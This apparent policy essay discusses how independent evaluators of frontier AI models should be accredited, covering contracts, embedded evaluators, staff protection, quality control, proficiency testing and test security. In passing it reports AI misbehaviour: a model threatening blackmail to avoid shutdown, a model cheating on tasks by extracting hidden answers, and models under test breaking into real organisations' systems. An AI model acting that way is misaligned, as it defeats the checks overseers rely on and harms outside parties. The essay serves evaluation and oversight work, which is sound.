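The reviewer also needs to know who signs reports. In a small evaluator it is often natural for the chief executive to sign everything, but she probably negotiates the contracts too, so she has the most to lose from offending a client. It would be safer for the person who led the technical work to sign, and for the chief executive to explain in writing any decision to overrule that person.

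A tester who loses an argument about the 12 runs should be able to put a signed note in the file, and the evaluator needs a rule for when a disagreement must appear in the published report. The reviewer should ask for examples of recorded disagreements. A small team may settle most disputes in conversation, but the reviewer should ask further questions if a large team has recorded no dissent in three years in a field where experts disagree about basic methods.

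### Corrections, redactions and vetoes

Developers have good reasons to read a draft, since the evaluator may have tested the wrong version of a model or may be about to publish a detail that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company dispute a finding with reasons, or fix the problem and have the evaluator test again, but not suppress a material finding. A panel of other evaluators would examine technical disputes, and any it could not resolve would stay visible in the record.

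Whether a developer has a right of correction or a veto depends on the wording of the contract. These three sample clauses are invented:

> Within ten working days of receiving the draft, the Developer may identify factual errors and supply evidence. The Evaluator alone decides whether to change the report.

> **Redaction:** "The Developer may require the Evaluator to remove a passage that discloses a trade secret or creates a security risk, but not because a finding is unfavourable. The Evaluator may state publicly that it removed material and how this affects its conclusions."

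> **Veto:** "The Evaluator shall not disclose Confidential Information without the Developer's prior written consent. Confidential Information includes all results of the evaluation."

The definition in the veto clause's second sentence lets the developer block the whole report. The first sentence alone might be harmless, and the clause looks like ordinary legal boilerplate. Some AI companies' contracts already bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent, according to a contract that Reuters saw and The Indian Express described. A reviewer who finds such a term has to check what "confidential" covers.

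Redaction is harder to oversee than correction because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the way a company trained its model may explain why the model hides its failures. If the developer alone decides what to cut, the evaluator can only complain in public that something is missing. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose sending the full report to the body that designates evaluators and, if action is needed, to a regulator or court.

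### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let *embedded evaluators* work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies reportedly feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

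The terms made public since then vary a good deal. On 15 October, Anthropic described three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI's agreements followed in November and include the pilots described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

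| Engagement | Employer of the embedded staff | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Accenture, which owns Faculty | Unsettled when announced; Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic | METR (six people) | METR; Anthropic has no veto over findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
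| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo Research (six people) | Apollo Research, subject to redactions and limits on using staff conversations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |

All of these people work for the evaluator, but the developer can still influence who is chosen. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. They would also let a company exclude, without explanation, a researcher who had criticized it harshly in an earlier report, so the contract should require a written reason for each refusal.

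Transluce has editorial control over its report, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models works as a partial veto that both sides agreed to in advance. If the worst deception appears only in an unreleased model, the public will not read about it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. That is much better than leaving the findings with the managers whose work Transluce examined, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

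Apollo's terms raise a different problem because they limit its use of what OpenAI staff tell it. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that documents tend to leave out.

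According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, and if anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. METR, by contrast, has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's Hugging Face inquiry, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Justified or not, the firings may make other employees reluctant to speak to an evaluator, which makes private interviews more important.

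OpenAI's other two agreements show why scope matters. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than what METR proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This work may be valuable, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent assessment, and an accrediting body should not treat it as one.

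It is harder to establish who can end these arrangements. Transluce's published terms do not cover early termination or what would happen to an unfinished report. OpenAI may not need to terminate the pilot, since it lasts six weeks from early December and OpenAI can decline to renew it. The two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the terms, so Transluce will probably be writing up the pilot while it negotiates the larger job. A reviewer should therefore look for a clause that preserves the right to publish after the engagement ends, whoever ends it.

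#### Anthropic and Accenture

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has the most extensive commercial ties to its client. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said each side expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

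Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced that they were forming a joint business group to sell AI to large companies and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its model, Claude. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this condition with the partnership. Accenture does not seem to meet the condition.

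A harsh report by Faculty could hurt sales at its parent company, Accenture, and Anthropic's rule for new evaluators would presumably let Anthropic approve that report before publication. Either would be a serious weakness alone, and together they leave very little to stop a bad result from going unpublished, even if everyone at Faculty is honest. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture also expects to work for other developers, which would spread its income but not remove the conflict.

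A reviewer would want to know whether anyone in the joint business group can see Faculty's drafts, and whether the pay of Faculty's managers depends on Accenture's sales of Claude. If Accenture cannot convincingly separate the two businesses, an accrediting body should not accredit Faculty for work on Anthropic's models.

A developer's right to approve an evaluator's reports needn't by itself bar the evaluator from accreditation. SecureBio started with a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the next. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio broader publication rights. New evaluators may have to start this way. The accrediting body can allow this, provided they don't put its mark on any report that needed the developer's approval.

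### Protection for the evaluator's staff

If managers soften a finding, the testers are often the only people who know. AI developers' own employees have faced a similar problem. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that 13 current and former workers signed a letter in 2024 complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. OpenAI had made some departing employees choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and risking their vested shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the provision and had removed it.

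Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI answered the letter partly by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline". A hotline is less useful in an evaluator with 20 staff, where the founder may answer it and can guess who called. Reports should go to an independent board member or an outside lawyer rather than to management. A reviewer can ask who receives the reports, how many arrived in the past two years and what happened to each. Former employees are worth interviewing too, since they have less to fear.

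The ban on retaliation has to cover more than dismissal, because a manager can also retaliate by taking a tester off the interesting projects or letting a contractor's agreement lapse. California's AB 1405 will forbid registered auditors from retaliating against employees who blow the whistle. An evaluator's policy should also protect contractors, as well as staff who work inside a developer, since the developer can withdraw their access.

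Embedded staff may have to sign confidentiality terms with both their employer and the developer. An exception in one agreement does not help if the other lacks it, so the reviewer must read both. Each should say that nothing in it prevents a person from reporting a suspected crime or serious danger to a public authority, and that the person need not ask permission or tell anyone afterwards.

The 2024 letter went further and asked companies not to punish people for publicly sharing confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This is probably too much to require of evaluators at present, because developers would respond by cutting their access. Leaving staff free to report to the authorities is a reasonable minimum.

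### Shared beliefs and social closeness

Friendship and shared opinions can also affect a finding. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and employees of frontier companies. The two groups share professional and social networks and tend to think alike about which AI risks matter. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this does not address non-financial ties.

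An evaluator may go easy on a developer because their staff are old friends, or exaggerate a danger because everyone in the office already believes in it. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, UK AISI found in July 2025 that many tests for *scheming* (whether a model secretly pursues its own aims) relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led to exaggerated conclusions. UK AISI compared them to research in the 1970s in which scientists, excited at the thought of talking to apes, read too much into stories of chimpanzees using sign language.

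In one well-known test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options until it made the threat. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. That is a legitimate purpose for a demonstration, but a reader could easily mistake the result for an estimate of how often models blackmail people.

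There is a good case, then, for checking for non-financial bias, but the check risks becoming a test of opinion. When Sacks responded to UK AISI's criticism, he said the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". A reviewer can check whether a study had a control condition, but has no reliable way to check such a claim about motive. An official who disliked an evaluator's politics could use a claim like that to refuse a licence. If an accrediting body treated a signature on the AI Evaluator Forum's letter as evidence of bias, it would lose many of the people qualified to do the work. A rule against people who think the risks are overblown would be just as bad.

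Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators can hold views and still be neutral, as long as those views do not decide the finding in advance. They leave how to measure political or ideological conflicts to further research. In the meantime, they propose procedures that work whatever the evaluator believes. The evaluator would record its questions and methods before testing, justify any later change, and separate planned tests from exploratory results. It would also state its value judgments openly and keep a record that connects each finding to the evidence.

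In the example of the 12 runs, the plan would define "hiding a failed check" before anyone saw the results. The evaluator would also run the model 200 times with no failed check to hide. If the scoring method still reported concealment in 10 of those runs, the original 12 would be very weak evidence of it. The evaluator would have to report this whether they feared deceptive AI or were sceptical of it.

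Questions about social ties should be factual. Staff who already declare relatives and past jobs at a developer can also declare that they live with or are close friends with someone who works there, without saying what they think about AI. Recusal cannot cover every acquaintance, because the field is so small that nearly everyone has met.

None of these procedures stops like-minded people from writing careful plans for the same narrow set of questions. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, so that evaluators do not decide which risks deserve regulation. An accrediting body could also ask applicants to show their planned tests to people outside the field, such as nurses or bank fraud investigators, and to answer any objections in writing.

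## Quality management: people, methods and records

Even an evaluator that is honest, well funded and free to publish can report a wrong number because somebody loaded last month's test set. A *quality management system* is an organisation's way of preventing such mistakes and finding those it misses. It consists of written procedures, people with the authority to enforce them, and records that let somebody else check what happened. The system can be simple. ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, no longer requires a quality manual, according to NATA's *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018), a clause-by-clause summary by Australia's accrediting body for laboratories.

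### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants a report in three weeks on how many of 100 hacking tasks its new model can solve. A reviewer who later opens the evaluator's file on this job should find a record of each step. Most of the records below come from ISO/IEC 17025, with some additions for AI.

| Step | Record in the file |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | A review, dated before the contract, of whether the evaluator understood the request, had the staff and computers for it, and had any conflicts of interest |
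| Staffing | The team's names and each person's authorisation for this method |
| Test plan | A dated plan with the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rules |
| Execution | Raw results saved as they appeared, the name of whoever ran each test, and a log of departures from the plan |
| Internal review | Comments and a signature from someone outside the team, dated before release, with the team's replies |
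| Report | The issued version, including the method, any departures, any subcontracted results and the name of the person who authorised it |
| Complaint | The complaint, the evidence, and a decision by someone who did not work on the evaluation |
| Correction | A new version that marks what changed and why, and a check of earlier work for the same error |

When accepting a job, the evaluator might realise that 100 tasks need five weeks. If it takes the job anyway, it has to cut something, and the file should show what it cut and who agreed. ISO/IEC 17025 lets clients ask for changes, but not changes that would compromise the laboratory's integrity or the validity of the results. The laboratory must also keep notes of relevant discussions with the client, so a reviewer can look for any message in which the developer asked for fewer attempts.

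The standard requires someone to review and authorise results before release, but NATA's summary does not include a rule that this person must come from outside the team. An accrediting body should add this rule, as it should for inspection bodies.

The report must separate information the developer supplied from what the evaluator found, and warn readers if the supplied information could affect the results. Brundage and colleagues also propose that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For example, a finding from the hacking tasks might lapse if the developer gives the model new tools.

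Suppose that two months later the developer complains that six of the tasks were impossible because a server was down. If this is true, the evaluator has to issue a corrected report. It also has to find out whether the same server failed during other clients' tests, and tell those clients if it did. Correcting the report is easy, but a busy organisation will be tempted to skip the work on other clients' tests, so reviewers should look for a record of it in the file.

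### Authorising staff and subcontractors

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory authorises people for particular activities, such as validating a method, analysing results or approving a report. An evaluator could authorise a researcher to run its hacking tests without letting her change the scoring rules or run the biology tests. The evaluator should also record why it authorised her, for example that she scored 50 old runs with known answers and then carried out one evaluation under supervision.

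Established laboratories often fail to meet the personnel requirements. A2LA, a US accrediting body, lists the standard's section on personnel among the ten areas where it most often finds nonconformities. It says the requirements aren't inherently difficult but can "fall through the cracks".

AI evaluators also have to decide what their staff need to know. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance and related work for *Going pro?*. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed on how much of each they need and how to apply it. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks for each specialism. Until such certificates are common, each evaluator has to write its own requirements, and a reviewer can ask whether they are specific enough to exclude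 anyone, which a requirement for "relevant experience" is not.

Skills also go out of date. Someone who learned to test chatbots may not know how an AI agent can tamper with its own score. Kalkar and colleagues cite a privacy qualification that professionals must renew every two years, which seems too long for this field. An evaluator could instead have all staff who score test runs mark the same set of examples every six months, and again after any major change of method. Anyone whose marks drifted from the agreed answers would stop scoring until they retrained.

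Under the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory is responsible for everything in its report except what the client supplied. In practice, it therefore still answers for a subcontractor's work, although this edition dropped the sentence that made it answerable to the client for that work. Kalkar and colleagues likewise propose keeping one lead organisation accountable when several specialists work together.

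The standard also does not allow a laboratory to claim conformity for work it always outsources. If an evaluator hires outside virologists for every biology test, its scope of accreditation should exclude those tests, and the virologists' organisation should apply for accreditation to do them.

### Proficiency testing

In *proficiency testing*, an organiser gives several evaluators the same prepared case and compares their answers against criteria set in advance. ISO/IEC 17025 calls for laboratories to take part in such comparisons where possible and appropriate. ANSI's *What Is ISO 17043?* puts reported errors at 0.012 to 0.6 per cent of laboratory test results. A reviewer who read a few dozen ordinary files could therefore easily miss a weakness that a prepared case would expose.

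ISO/IEC 17043 sets the rules for organisers. The final draft of the current edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2023), allows the case to be a data set, which means it can consist of recordings of an AI system at work. The organiser must:

- design the test, judge the answers and approve the report itself, though it may take outside advice;
- guard against collusion between participants;
- make sure that nobody gains from learning the right answers early;
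- tell participants to treat the case like routine work, unless the test needs something different;
- keep participants' identities confidential unless they agree otherwise.

Because of the confidentiality rule, an accrediting body that wants to see an applicant's results should make the applicant's consent a condition of applying.

#### A planted fault

An organiser might send four evaluators two sets of 100 recorded runs in which an AI agent attempts hacking tasks. In the first set, the agent appears to succeed 40 times, but in 10 of those runs it copied the answer from a file that the organiser had deliberately left where the agent could find it. The instructions count copying as failure, so the correct score is 30 per cent. The second set has no such fault and the same correct score. The organiser decides beforehand to accept any score within two percentage points of the correct one.

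| Evaluator | Set with the fault | Set without a fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, reports copying | 30%, reports nothing | Pass |
| B | 31%, reports copying | 30%, reports nothing | Pass |
| C | 40%, reports nothing | 30%, reports nothing | Missed the fault |
| D | 30%, reports copying | 24%, reports copying | False alarm |

C's software only checked whether the final answer was right, and nobody read the runs. C could fix this by having a person read a random sample of the successful runs. A reader who sampled 5 of the 40 would have had a 22 per cent chance of missing all 10 copied answers, and one who sampled 10 would have had a chance below 4 per cent. C would also have to look for the same mistake in its past reports and pass a new case, since it now knows the answer to this one.

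D rejected six honest solutions. Without the fault-free set, D would have looked as good as A, and an evaluator could pass every test by treating anything unusual as cheating.

The organiser knows the correct score because it built the case. ISO also lets organisers use a *consensus value* calculated from the participants' results, which would be risky in a small field where evaluators share tools. If three of the four had used C's software, the consensus would have been about 40 per cent, and the one careful evaluator would have failed.

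Test cases are hard to prepare. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded test of whether a language model could find flaws planted in medical prediction software. Before the first run, the researchers discovered that their tool's error messages revealed the layer of code that added the flaws, and that one planted flaw had almost no effect. If they hadn't fixed both problems, the language model could have passed by reading an error message or failed by missing a flaw that was barely detectable.

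*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports a larger exercise in which a company ran 2,940 evaluations with its own verification tool, using 60 cases and four families of faults. The tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean records, which is a good result but still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 5 per cent. The company was also testing itself, and the faults it used did not include prompt injection, in which hidden text gives an AI agent new instructions.

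According to Kalkar and colleagues, proficiency testing for AI evaluators does not exist yet. The nearest equivalent is the joint exercises of the government AI institutes. Adan and colleagues count three between November 2024 and July 2025, and found no later published one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes part of the third, in which institutes measured how often AI judges disagreed with human judges across nine languages. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to grade the institutes. ISO usually separates trials of a method from tests of the participants, because a trial of a method only works if the participants are already competent. Still, an accrediting body could use the institutes' arrangements for sharing tasks and add a planted fault.

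### Keeping the method under control

Evaluators have little official guidance on how to document a test. Consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US government's measurement institute. The guidance that NAAIMES issued in July does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, or the interpretation of results, which make up much of a frontier evaluator's work. A reviewer will therefore often have to hold an evaluator to its own written rules.

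**Scoring rules** should be specific enough for someone unfamiliar with them to apply. Many evaluators now use a language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can greatly affect the results. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for illegitimate shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 26.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8 per cent, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4 per cent. An evaluator that changed judges between two reports could therefore report that cheating had nearly doubled in a model that had not changed. The file should include the judge's exact version and instructions. The study also stopped models from judging their own work, after GPT-5.2 flagged its own solutions less often than those of other models.

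**Version records** should cover the tested model, the test set and the scoring software. In the same study, about 3 per cent of the sampled problems were defective, with wrong reference answers or impossible conditions. An evaluator that repairs such problems has made a slightly different test and should give it a new version number. The model's public name is not enough to identify the version tested, because a developer can update a model without renaming it.

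**A log of departures** records every change from the test plan. ISO/IEC 17025 allows a departure if the laboratory has documented, justified and authorised it and the client has accepted it. Requiring the client's acceptance makes sense when a steel company wants to know how strong its own steel is, but an AI developer could withhold acceptance to block a change that might expose a problem. An accrediting body should therefore require evaluators to inform the developer of departures but not to get its consent.

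A long log isn't necessarily a bad sign. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their methods and scope as issues emerge. The timing of each change matters most. In the medical software test, the researchers amended seven points of their plan, all before they had any replies that could have influenced them. If an evaluator changes a rule after seeing the results, it should also report the result under the old rule.

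**Stated uncertainty** shows how far a score might have moved by chance. If a model solves 30 of 100 separate tasks, the 95 per cent range runs from about 22 to 40 per cent, so a later model that solves 35 is not clearly better. If the evaluator ran only 10 tasks 10 times each, the range could be much wider, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. NIST tested more advanced statistical methods on results from 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases these methods measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A small evaluator could use a simpler calculation, as long as its report explains what the range leaves out.

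### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's (2026) test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June showed how much a result can depend on one scoring rule. METR measured the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR defined cheating in writing as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. It then calculated the result in three ways.

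| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each scoring rule has an argument in its favor. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model can do within the rules, which is what an employer would want to know. Someone worried about the model breaking into computers might prefer to count cheating as success, since a real attacker doesn't have to follow rules. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, even though it looks neutral.

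METR published all three results and said that none was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. If METR had published only one figure, readers could not have known that another reasonable rule would have changed it by a factor of more than 20.

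Having a standard scoring rule also helped. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, although METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. An evaluator that needs a developer's approval to publish can defend its headline figure much more easily if it chose the scoring rule before seeing the results.

A reviewer of such a case would want the dated rule, a list of the flagged runs, and an account of how the evaluator looked for cheating. The last item is easy to forget, but it matters because an undetected attempt counts as a success under all three rules. The file should also contain the exact instructions given to the model, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

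### Controlled methods and valid methods

METR set a clear rule and disclosed its work thoroughly, yet it had no reliable number. A governance review can establish that a method is *controlled*, meaning that the evaluator wrote down its rules, followed them and recorded any changes. Whether the method is *valid* is a scientific question. To find out whether solving hacking puzzles predicts success against a real company, researchers would have to run a validation study, perhaps comparing models' puzzle scores with their performance on real networks whose owners had agreed to the test.

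ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to *validate* its own methods and any standard method it uses outside the intended scope. For other standard methods, it only has to *verify* that it can perform them properly. A validation record contains the procedure, the requirements, the results and a statement that the method is valid for its intended use. Frontier evaluators invent many of their own tests, so reviewers should expect to see these records often.

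A governance reviewer can check that the validation record exists and covers the version in use, but needs a specialist to judge whether it is convincing. Kalkar and colleagues point to nuclear power, where US licensing guidance covers comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. They also want evaluators to disclose when no validated method exists for a question. A reviewer can check this without technical knowledge by looking for such disclosures in past reports.

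Validation studies need controls of their own. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a common type of validation study, in which researchers alter a benchmark's questions and check whether the scores change. They identified five types of software failure that can produce a conclusion without leaving any sign in the published numbers. When they applied a six-point check to their own tests of two models on five benchmarks, no result qualified as confirmatory. This small case study can't show how common the problem is, but it gives reviewers a reason to ask for the same version records and departure logs for a validation study as for any other evaluation.

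### Requirements for a five-person evaluator

A five-person evaluator is too small to have a quality department and doesn't need one. Even ISO/IEC 17025 is fairly flexible. For example, it requires a laboratory to consider risks but not to have a formal risk management process. The accrediting body should identify the purpose of each requirement and accept any arrangement that achieves it.

| Purpose | Large evaluator | Evaluator with five staff |
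|---|---|---|
| Catch errors before release | A separate review team | A colleague who did not work on the test, or a paid outsider |
| Keep unqualified people off a test | A training programme and database | A one-page list of who may do what, with dates and reasons |
| Reconstruct a result | Specialised records software | A code repository that keeps every old version, and a text file of departures |
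| Decide complaints fairly | A complaints officer | An independent board member or an outside expert |
| Check that the system works | An internal audit team | A yearly exchange of checks with another small evaluator |

Having evaluators check each other is cheap, but two that do so every year may start to go easy on each other, so they should change partners from time to time. An outside checker also needs access to confidential results. The evaluator has to get the developer's permission for that in the original contract, because if it waits until the draft is ready, the developer can delay the report by refusing.

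An evaluator with five staff is sometimes too small for even a simple arrangement. NATA notes that a one-person laboratory will need outside help with complaints, because somebody uninvolved has to approve the outcome. A five-person evaluator is in much the same position if four of its staff worked on the evaluation and the fifth negotiated the contract. Similarly, if only one of the five understands virology, none of her colleagues can properly check her work, so the evaluator must either pay another virologist to do it or leave biology out of its scope.

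## Security and the safe conduct of tests

An evaluator must protect what it holds, such as passwords for unreleased models, and stop its tests from harming outsiders. The danger to outsiders became clear in the summer of 2026, when several AI companies and a government institute disclosed that models under test had attacked real organisations. An evaluator can guard its clients' secrets well and still run a dangerous test, so a reviewer has to check both.

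### Protecting what the evaluator holds

An evaluator of frontier models may have access to unreleased models and hold developers' trade secrets, its own unpublished test questions and hazardous findings, such as a transcript in which a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The test questions need protection from the assessed developer as well as from thieves, because a model trained on them will get a misleadingly high score. When an evaluator sends questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can usually record them, so the contract should limit how long the developer keeps them and forbid training on them.

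Kalkar and colleagues would have the designating body, or a contractor it trusts, check an evaluator's physical security, computer security and staff. This seems better than leaving these checks to developers. A developer could use a security objection to keep out a critical evaluator, and an evaluator with five clients might have to pass five different inspections. Kalkar and colleagues also insist that security terms must not let a company withhold evidence the assessment needs. An evaluator that mishandled secrets would lose its designation and could face legal action.

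Most of the checks are simple. The reviewer compares the list of people who can reach a client's models and files with the list of people working for that client, then picks a few former employees and looks up when their accounts closed. Someone also has to monitor how staff and others use the accounts, because a stolen access key can go unnoticed for weeks, as METR's did. Vetting should cover contractors and be stricter for someone who handles a model without safeguards than for someone who edits reports.

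Keeping clients' information separate is harder, because an evaluator's hacking team may test two rivals' unreleased models in the same month, and testers can remember what they saw even if the files are stored separately. A large evaluator can assign different people to each client, and one too small to do so can at least tell both clients and record who worked on what. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The report should then disclose that the rest of the team relied on evidence they had not seen.

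A sensible retention rule would require evaluators to keep transcripts and settings for a fixed period, in sealed storage if necessary, and to delete trade secrets that aren't needed to reconstruct the result. Developers will often want an evaluator to delete everything soon after a job, but Anthropic could discover its 2026 incidents only because it still had old transcripts to reread. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a client should be able to find out months later whether a faulty set-up affected its tests.

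The evaluator also needs a written procedure for leaks, including who tells the client and how soon. This procedure is especially relevant for applicants in California, where SB 813 makes cybersecurity lapses a possible reason to suspend an IVO.

### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. An organisation that wants a certificate decides which parts of its work the system will cover, assesses the risks to the information in those parts and chooses measures to reduce them. It then compares its choices with the 93 measures listed in the 2022 edition and justifies any it leaves out. The list includes staff screening, access rights, deletion, monitoring and incident response. An outside certifier then audits the system, usually on a three-year cycle.

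A reviewer who sees a current certificate can skip many routine questions, but should still read its scope. The certificate might cover the evaluator's office network but not the rented computers where it runs unreleased models. The reviewer should also ask for the *statement of applicability*, which lists the chosen measures and the reasons for any omissions.

The standard lets each organisation decide how much risk it will accept, so two certified evaluators could differ greatly in how well they would withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service. For evaluators that hold the most dangerous material, an accrediting body would have to set its own minimum level of protection and might hire specialists to try to break in.

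An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate gives the least assurance about harm to outsiders. The standard's risk assessment concerns the loss, corruption or exposure of the organisation's own information. Some of the listed measures, such as separating networks, would also help to contain an AI agent, but an auditor could find them adequate for protecting files without considering whether an agent might attack outsiders. When the cybersecurity firm Irregular ran tests that went wrong in 2026, the people harmed were not its clients. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that anyone breached a client's systems or leaked a client's data.

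### The 2026 incidents

Developers hire firms such as Irregular to test how well a model can hack before they release it. A common test is the *capture-the-flag exercise*, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers often turn off some of the model's usual safeguards to measure the most it can do.

In the exercises that went wrong, developers told their models that they had no internet access, although the models did have it. Some models attacked real organisations that they mistook, at least at first, for part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 past test runs found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*,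 a September update added a fourth incident, also in an environment that the same partner had built.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website because the site shared a name with the fictional target. Meta said that a model had exploited a weakness in another company's service during an Irregular test (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google was last, confirming on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

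#### Who approved the set-up

Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular have explained how the models got online, but none of them has named anyone who approved the settings. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither side knew the connection was open. Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations of how these "typically internet-enabled" tests would run. If so, each side could have assumed the other had settled the procedures and safeguards.

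Irregular attributes the clash of names to "human oversight". Its staff normally check that an invented company doesn't share a name with a real one, but this time they missed a little-known website. They were also working fast. Irregular says a job typically involves at least thousands of simulations and takes 48 to 72 hours. A reviewer should ask who at the evaluator can delay a run under such a deadline, and whether anyone has ever done so.

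The developer also has to decide whether to agree to turn off the safeguards. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that questioned the company's "governance for authorizing reduced safety guardrails" in tests, and its containment and monitoring.

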